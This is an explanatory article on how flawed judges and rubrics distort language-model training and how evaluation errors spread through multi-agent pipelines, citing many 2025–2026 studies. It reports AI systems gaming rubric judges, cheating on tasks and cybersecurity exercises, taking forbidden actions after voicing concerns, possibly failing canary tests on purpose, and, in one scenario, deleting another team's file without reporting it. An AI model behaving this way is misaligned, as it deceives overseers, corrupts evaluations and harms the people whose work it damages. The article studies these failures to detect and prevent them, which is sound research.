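Suppose four equally good answers deserve 0.60 each, but the judge wrongly credits one of them with an extra criterion and gives it 0.70. That answer's advantage is 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. An error of only 0.01 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation σ removes the size of the difference. When answers are otherwise equal, a small judging error can therefore determine what the model learns.

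The model then writes more answers of the kind that earned the undeserved credit, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the mistake. Criteria that appear in many rubrics make this worse. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "well-organized". A model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion on every prompt, whatever the summary contains.

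### When scores rise and quality falls

Yang and colleagues measured this by training Qwen3-8B on medical questions and having two judges grade its answers on a separate medical benchmark every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the training rewards, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no role in training. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak, and by the end every answer ran to the maximum length.

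If one judge were simply more lenient than the other, its scores would be higher throughout, but the two curves would not move in opposite directions. Sonnet's errors might still have changed as the model's style changed, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

#### Errors by the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

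| Subject | Weak training judge | Stronger training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, the model was therefore mostly learning to earn undeserved credit. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds and in similar proportions. In a third of all cases, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. In others, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

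#### Gaps in the rubric

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The three outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

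The likely cause is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since nobody retrained the model on rubrics with more penalties.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself. In an experiment with the small model Qwen3-4B, training raised the score on ordinary medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. As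 in the memo that scored 94 percent with the wrong recommendation, easy points made up for missing the decision that mattered. Shortening the answers by 42 percent did not restore the score, so length alone was not the problem.

This doesn't happen on every subject. In the same experiment, two judges without a rubric both nearly always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing. On science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of comparisons and the other in 90 percent. A developer who used only one of them would have seen a clear result and missed the disagreement.

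Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that the total score can also rise while the scores for some qualities covered by the rubric fall steadily, so it is worth plotting each quality's score separately.

#### The same effect without training a model

Rewriting a worker's prompt until its score improves can produce similar results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes an automatic optimiser that revised the instructions for an agent reviewing contracts. The optimiser identified words that the judge of the agent's reasoning favoured and added them to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision at finding contract defects did not improve. In another case, agents passed all 47 tests when they could reach stored answers, but only 68.1 percent once the tests ran in a sealed environment.

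### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a better judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw fewer errors with GPT-OSS-120B. But training requires a verdict on every answer the model tries, and Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token as the one they trained with. A better judge also does not fix gaps in the rubric.

#### Grouping criteria

A developer can change how the criteria combine into a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if it describes the answer.

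Suppose ten criteria have equal weight, and three of them form a group that adds to the reward only if all three are met. With a plain sum, becoming 10 percentage points more likely to meet one criterion always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. In the group, the same improvement adds little if the model usually fails the other two criteria, so the model gains less from meeting only the easy ones. Assuming independence, the improvement adds about 0.001 if the model meets each of the other two 20 percent of the time, and 0.024 if it meets each 90 percent of the time.

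A developer can check such incentives before training by editing answers and measuring how the reward changes. The table gives the change in points for 300 medical cases. Harmless rewording changed both rewards by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
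| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, a model gained more from mentioning an item than it lost by leaving out the key advice. Training with the groups gave a score of 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, compared with 26.0 under the weighted sum, with no loss on the ordinary criteria. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because credit for one group can make up for failing another.

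#### Withholding criteria

Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut could earn credit every time. They scored all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, which kept the scores comparable. With half the criteria left out, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was about 2 points higher on the medical benchmark and 7 points higher on science than with the full rubric. Peak scores were almost the same. The method slowed the decline without stopping it, and leaving out 60 percent was slightly worse than leaving out none. Each figure comes from a single training run.

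Near-duplicate criteria weaken this defence. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Dropping them together raises that to 50 percent, and doing so improved the results further.

Criteria can also be kept out of training altogether, as the doctors' criteria were. This detects a problem if the test is large enough, but doesn't prevent it. In Wahi's largest suite, a revised prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that the optimiser could see and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 that it could not. Most of the other suites had only four to eight hidden cases, or none.

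Hidden cases also need correct labels. A bug in the software that loaded Wahi's labels marked some contracts as compliant although they lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match the wrong labels. Hidden cases from the same source could have contained the same mistake.

#### Checks by program

Wahi's solution is to let ordinary programs overrule the model that reviews each proposed change. These programs limit how much a change may add, check that the output format still works, and rerun the tests afterwards. Over roughly 50 rounds, they stopped or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of the 13, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

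The suites also include *canary cases*, which no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Such a case can reveal cheating by a method nobody anticipated, but an agent that recognised it could fail it on purpose. Programs find only what someone wrote them to find. All of Wahi's agents and judges came from one model family, so the record of 13 may not carry over to other systems.

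#### Refreshing rubrics and retraining evaluators

People who write a fixed rubric can't anticipate habits that the model develops during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite, but did not test, a 2025 method by Rezaei and colleagues that adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. Adding criteria is also risky, because the drift caused by a badly edited rubric carries over to models trained on it.

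DeepSeek retrained the evaluator on the worker's latest output. This keeps the evaluator trained on the kinds of faults it has to find, but the published results don't compare it with a fixed evaluator, so they don't show how much the retraining helped.

It may be simplest to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As long as training works, the model's answers with and without the rubric become more alike. With the weak judge, they stopped becoming more alike partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the outside models' scores peaked. The training judge's score kept rising.

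### How often agents cheat now

Evaluators increasingly judge agents that have been through this kind of training, and some of those agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. The table shows some of Gray Swan's results.

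| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. An evaluator that checked only the free space would have passed the work.

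The choice of worker can matter more than the choice of evaluator. An evaluator that catches 90 percent of cheating would miss about 8 cases in 10,000 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 in the same number of runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating rates on a team's own tasks may differ considerably from these, especially when the tasks are hard and a shortcut is available.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited every run. The models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 percent honestly, so an evaluator that compared answers with the key would have accepted many answers obtained by cheating. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning.

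Catching this requires a record of what the agent did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and marks each step that broke the rules. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the model can miss violations. Sometimes the agent's reasoning makes a violation easy to identify. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway.

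Agents that work in groups cheat too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see anything from a teammate, 33 percent of the agents cheated.

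## How evaluation errors spread between agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, a wrong verdict can affect work that the evaluator never sees. Suppose a town asks whether it should install four fast chargers for electric cars. A planner turns the request into a specification, a researcher collects prices, an analyst calculates the costs, a writer drafts the report and an editor finishes it. An evaluator checks each stage. An error can spread in four ways:

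- The specification is wrong. The planner writes "fourteen chargers", the later agents follow it, and evaluators that compare their work with the specification accept it.
- An evaluator accepts wrong work. The researcher reports the price of a slower charger. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, so the evaluator of the next stage finds no fault in it.
- An evaluator rejects correct work. The analyst includes demand charges, and the evaluator wrongly objects that the electricity price already covers them. The analyst removes them, and the evaluator accepts the damaged version because it now meets the objection.
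- The system stores criticism as fact. An evaluator writes that the chargers could pay for themselves in two years only if cars used them day and night, which is unrealistic. The agents' shared memory keeps only "the chargers pay for themselves in two years".

False rejections are common even with a fairly good evaluator. One that accepts 90 percent of correct work will reject at least one of five correct first drafts 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Most needless revisions probably do no harm, since criticism in the SEPAL experiment seldom turned right answers into wrong ones. But an evaluator that asked for a harmful change is unlikely to catch the damage in the next round.

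*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives one example of each kind of wrong verdict, both from agents that estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

### Five stages in a row

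With the evaluator from the earlier examples, 87.5 percent of accepted work is correct. If a project has five such stages and their errors are independent, all five are correct with probability 0.875⁵, or about 51 percent. The table shows how this probability depends on the evaluator when 70 percent of attempts are correct at every stage and workers retry until the evaluator accepts.

| Evaluation at each stage | Each stage correct | All five correct |
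|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 17% |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.3 | 87.5% | 51% |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 95.5% | 79% |
| Three independent judges with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, all of which must accept | 98.4% | 92% |

A final evaluator that judges the finished project can help. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, it accepts 61 percent of projects, and 76 percent of those are correct. But each rejection may mean repeating all five stages, unless the evaluator can tell which stage went wrong.

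Later agents may also notice earlier mistakes. Suppose each later stage has a 20 percent chance of finding and repairing any given error from an earlier one. An error in the first stage then has a 41 percent chance of surviving all four later stages (0.8⁴). The last stage needs the best evaluator because no later stage can repair its errors. With these repairs, the chance that the finished project is correct rises from 51 to 64 percent.

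Dependence between errors can make the result better or worse. The chance that all five stages are correct is

q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅,

where qₖ is the chance that stage k is correct when all the earlier stages are. If 0.875 is the figure for stages with correct inputs, the answer is 51 percent whether or not a wrong price also spoils the cost calculation. What changes is the amount of repair. With independent errors, an average of 0.6 stages per project are wrong. If an error spoils every stage after it, the average is 1.6.

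Errors may also cluster because some projects are harder than others. If each stage is always correct in half of the projects and has a 75 percent chance of being correct in the other half, its average accuracy is still 87.5 percent, but all five stages are correct in 62 percent of projects. In a chain, shared errors concentrate the failures in fewer projects, whereas they make a panel of judges less reliable.

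Later evaluators cannot correct a wrong specification if they all use it as their standard. If the specification is right for 90 percent of projects, one project in ten will be wrong even when every evaluator applies the specification perfectly.

### Measuring how errors grow

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computation the same. When agents worked independently and the system combined their outputs, errors in the record of the run grew by a factor of 17.2. They grew by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent checked the outputs before the system combined them.

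The factor for whole tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3, which suggests that most of the additional errors did not decide whether a task succeeded. The figure of 17.2 reflects mistakes that reached the combined result unchecked, not agents misleading one another, since the independent agents never read one another's work. The benefit of using several agents with a central checker also depended on the task. Centralized coordination did 80.8 percent better than a single agent in financial analysis, but every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70 percent worse on planning tasks whose steps depended on one another.

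In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how planted errors spread through six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. They ran each question with and without a planted error, then measured how much each agent's inputs and outputs differed between the two runs. In some tests they gave the error to every agent that received the shared input, which mimics a wrong specification. In others they gave it to one agent, which is closer to a false acceptance.

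Yu and colleagues used these pairs to estimate how much of a difference each agent passes on. Suppose the analyst passes on 80 percent of an error and the writer passes on half of what it receives. Then 40 percent of the error (0.8 × 0.5) reaches the draft through the analyst. If the writer also reads the researcher's notes, and another 30 percent reaches the draft through them, the total is 70 percent. The full model adds up the contributions from all such paths. It also tracks four kinds of error separately, including factual errors and departures from the source, because one kind can turn into another as it passes between agents.

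The model's predictions of how much errors would spread under each condition had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the individual agents. A developer could therefore learn something about the whole system by testing agents separately. But the scores measure how far planted errors spread, not how often real tasks fail, and all the agents ran on Qwen models.

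Yu and colleagues also used the method to choose where to intervene. It picks the agent whose output worsened by more than its inputs explain and gives that agent retrieved evidence. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than with no retrieval, and the system used 16 percent more tokens. Giving evidence to any agent would probably have produced some of this gain.

### A proof system that could not approve a proof

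In *VIVA LA VIDA* (October 2026), Xu, Zheng and Han followed false rejections and stored criticism through a system they built to work on an open problem in mathematics. They recorded the system's model calls. In the problem, two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The question is the largest share the adversary can erase with the receiver still able to recover the message. Mathematicians know the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

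No program could check the proofs, so every check came from a language model:

1. A prover wrote an attempt, with help from tools and copies of itself.
2. A coordinator decided whether the attempt claimed to be a complete proof, but not whether it was right.
3. If it did, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it. The system accepted the proof only if all three approved.
4. An extractor searched the attempts and the reviews for lemmas (smaller results that a proof can use) and stored them in a library for later provers.

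Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, using each of the three models as the prover once. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Of 37 attempts, 12 reached the three verifiers, and none received unanimous approval.

#### Failed calls recorded as rejections

Ten of the 36 reviews contained no judgment, all of them from the Claude verifier. In eight, the harness could not parse an answer, and in the other two, the call returned an error. The harness recorded all ten as "not approved", the same as a rejection. Because the rule required unanimity, the system could not have accepted any proof in 10 of the 12 cases. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the researchers to the failures.

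Both design choices were cautious. Counting a failed call as a rejection keeps unchecked proofs from passing, and requiring unanimity reduces false acceptances. But together they made the verifier reject nearly every proof. Less frequent failures would still do some harm. The panel of three judges described earlier accepts 72.9 percent of correct work. If each judge independently fails to return a readable verdict 5 percent of the time, and the harness counts this as a rejection, the panel accepts only 62.5 percent.

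The mistake did not change any of the 12 outcomes. The GPT verifier returned a judgment every time and never approved, so a system that recorded abstentions correctly would still have rejected all 12 attempts. But if the prover had found a correct proof, the system would probably have rejected it. The harness also sent the verifiers' reasons back to the prover, so the prover could receive a parsing error presented as criticism of its mathematics.

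#### Three contested approvals

Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected. All three gave the answer as exactly 2/3, and Gemini's review described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. The Claude verifier worked in only two of the 12 cases, so in at least one of these three, only the GPT verifier rejected the proof.

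Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models protected the system. That is plausible, but no expert judged the three attempts, and they did not compare this setup with repeated reviews by one model. A second review by Gemini might also have found the faults.

#### Refutations stored as lemmas

The library gained 93 lemmas during the runs, 69 from proof attempts and 24 from reviews. Every review was of an attempt the system had rejected, so about a quarter of the new lemmas came from criticism of failed attempts.

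One stored statement was that setting p equal to 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, "not 5/8". The arithmetic is right, but the verifier had written the statement to show that a proof's own numbers did not give its stated result. Without that context, a later prover could mistake it for a fact about the problem. Other stored statements were true but useless, such as one that amounted to saying that any number above 3/5 exceeds 3/5.

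When processing proofs, the extractor kept only results that the source both stated and proved. It stored an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of eight attempts that a test prompt had told the prover to invent, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. The same rule fails with critiques, because a critique can state and prove a result that holds only under the assumption being disputed.

Later provers did see these lemmas. Of the 1,469 answers to their library searches, 174 (11.8 percent) cited at least one lemma from a critique, and 168 of those answers went to the run with GPT as the prover. None of that run's attempts had reached the verifiers, so it had produced no critiques of its own. The lemmas came from the other runs through the shared library.

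These figures show where lemmas came from and whether provers saw them, but not whether the lemmas were false or did damage. To measure damage, the researchers would have to rerun the system without the lemmas from critiques and compare the proofs. They studied only three runs on one problem, and do not know why the Claude verifier failed so often. The percentages may be very different in other systems.

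### Where errors enter long tasks

To see how common verification failures are, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types. Their taxonomy, called MAST, groups these under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Verification accounts for 23.5 percent of the failures:

| Type | Share of all failures |
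|---|---|
| The system stops too early | 6.2% |
| It checks nothing, or only part of the work | 8.2% |
| It checks the work but reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

The verifiers in many of the systems made only superficial checks. In one test, adding a check of the overall goal improved success by 15.6 percent. Most failures were not caused by the verifier, but a better one might have caught some of them too.

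MAST classifies failures by symptom, and the same symptom can have different origins. Wang and colleagues assigned the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of the 95 failed runs they studied. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of the 44 and an invented fact in another 16. In six, an agent had garbled the task when passing it on, so the verifier checked a solution to the wrong problem. The rest began with misread observations or a faulty brief. A verifier would have needed the source of the claim to catch an invented fact, and the user's original request to catch a garbled task.

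*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that some MAST failure types, such as conversation resets, apply only when agents share a process. Agents that work for different people and keep private information can fail in other ways, for instance when one agent never discovers what another can do.

#### Early errors and late symptoms

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first error that led to the failure typically came 18 percent of the way through, and the failure appeared about two-thirds of the run later. In 42 percent of these errors, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision, and in 26 percent it made something up. In teams where a manager assigned work to experts, a fifth of the failures began when the manager passed on a wrong version of the task.

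An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents notice an error and recover.

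The table shows which checks could have detected the original error. The last column gives the number of runs in which each check was the most direct remedy.

| Check | Could reach the error | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the worker ignored | 74% | 11 runs |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Comparing beliefs with the environment before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
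| A rule that ends stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% | 20 runs |

A judge could address the most errors, but a record of sources was most often the direct remedy, mainly because it would have blocked invented facts before any agent used them. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

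Claude made these judgments, and no person checked a sample of them. In 59 percent of the runs that had a human label, the origin Claude chose was within one step of that label. The two need not match, because the human label marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and the origin can be earlier.

### Checking every intermediate step

If errors enter early, it seems best to check each step before the next agent uses it. In *MAS-ProVe*, Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on six multi-agent systems. At each step, the system produced three continuations and a verifier chose the best. The verifier made this choice either after each agent acted or after each round of the whole system.

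The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with GPT-5-mini as both worker and judge.

| System | No checks | Judge after each agent | Judge after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 61.9 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| AFlow | 59.7 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| ADAS | 54.2 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| MaAS | 58.3 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| DyLAN | 65.6 | 70.0 | 71.1 |
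| MAS-Zero | 35.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |

Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking intermediate steps does not consistently help, but their figures for the judge are more encouraging. The judge raised the average in 29 of 36 comparisons across this exam, the 2024 one and a set of web research questions. Models trained to give numerical scores did worse, perhaps because they had learned from the work of single agents.

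Still, many of the gains were small and uncertain. Each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem can move a score by three or four points, and some results varied by 15 points between repeats. The systems with a judge also chose from three continuations at every step, while those without one had a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

The checks mostly made a system more reliable on problems that it had previously solved only some of the time. They rarely turned a problem it had always failed into one it always solved, because a judge cannot choose a correct continuation if all three are wrong.

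A summary of the history was enough for the judge. For MaAS, which produced the longest records, the full history took about 8,800 tokens per question and a summary took about 650. The system solved 84.7 percent of the 2024 problems when the judge read the summary and 80.6 percent when it read the full history, a difference that could be chance. Using summaries can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to check every step, although someone still has to write or generate them.

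### Finding the responsible agent and step

After a failure, a developer has to find out where it began. The usual target is the *decisive step*, the earliest step at which one corrected action would have turned failure into success. Testing this directly would mean correcting a step and running everything after it again, for many different steps. *AgentLocate*, which Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Broke the System?*, has a model estimate the answer from the log instead:

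1. A judge reads the log and names an agent and a step.
2. Three evaluators read the same log and the judge's answer. They use the same model with different instructions, one of which asks for evidence before a verdict. Each gives its own answer, reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The method adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the highest total.
4. The developer fine-tunes the judge on these results, and the fine-tuned judge then analyses new failures alone.

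Suppose one evaluator chooses step 4 with a confidence of 0.9, and the other two choose step 6 with 0.6 and 0.5. Step 6 wins because its confidence scores add up to 1.1. This method works only if an evaluator's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. The evaluators may also lean towards the judge's answer, because they all see it first.

The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned judge, which is based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The judge read either the whole log at once or one more step at a time.

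| Runs | Reading method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, about 9 steps | Whole log | 69% | 38% |
| Short, about 9 steps | Step by step | 69% | 33% |
| Long, about 50 steps | Whole log | 63% | 17% |
| Long, about 50 steps | Step by step | 50% | 38% |

This method was usually better than the others tested, but it names the wrong step most of the time, so a developer should treat its answer as a suggestion about where to start reading. The percentages imply only 42 short test runs and 24 long ones, so the difference between 17 and 38 percent on long runs is five runs. Stronger judges may do better, although a fine-tuned GPT-4o was no more accurate than Qwen on the short runs overall.

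Attribution methods often blame the wrong agent when a mistake becomes visible late. The agents they misjudged most often included the verification agent in the short runs and the web-browsing agent in the long ones. Both agents also frequently caused real failures. A team that relies on such a method may spend time tuning an evaluator when the main problem was the bad work it received.

The answer key for the long runs is also flawed. Wang and colleagues found that a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 runs in the full set. In 25 of these, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25, most often the web-browsing agent. A method can therefore score well on some of these runs by blaming an agent for the harness's answer. As in the mathematics study, the harness made a failed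 model call look like an agent's decision.

### Remedies for each route

A wrong specification is easiest to catch before anyone works from it, when an evaluator can compare it with the user's request. The final evaluator should receive that request as well. In the charger example, it could check that the town asked for four chargers, even if every other agent had worked on fourteen. Keeping the specification general, as Rajasekaran did, also helps.

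For false rejections, the first step is to record abstentions separately. A unanimous panel then has three possible results:

| Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|
| All judges approve | Accept |
| At least one judge rejects | Reject, and send only the real objections to the worker |
| No judge rejects, but at least one abstains | Undecided; repeat the failed call or alert a person |

The harness should also report how often each judge abstains, even when another judge's rejection settles the result. In the mathematics study, this count would have exposed the faulty verifier after a few reviews. Recording abstentions separately does not help when a judge objects but is mistaken. In that case, the harness can keep the rejected draft and let the worker answer the objection with evidence, so that a later evaluator can restore the correct version.

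When a false acceptance is discovered, the system has to withdraw whatever depended on it, which requires a record of which outputs used which inputs. If the charger price turns out to be wrong, the harness can use this record to mark the cost calculation and the draft as unverified and keep the map of possible sites. Without it, the team has to redo everything or guess what the error affected. Xu and colleagues' system stored links between attempts and the lemmas taken from them, but never used the links to mark lemmas from rejected attempts as provisional. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related safeguard that tracks how claims derive from one another, and it kept errors from spreading to the final result in most runs.

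The simplest way to keep agents from treating criticism as fact is to extract no lemmas from reviews, but this loses any useful results the reviews contain. Xu and colleagues also suggest storing each statement with a label that gives its role, such as "established while refuting attempt 12", and showing the label whenever an agent retrieves the statement. The label must include the assumption under which the statement holds, because a prover that reads only "from a review" cannot tell whether p = 4/9 is a result or part of a refutation. A further filter could remove statements that are true but useless.
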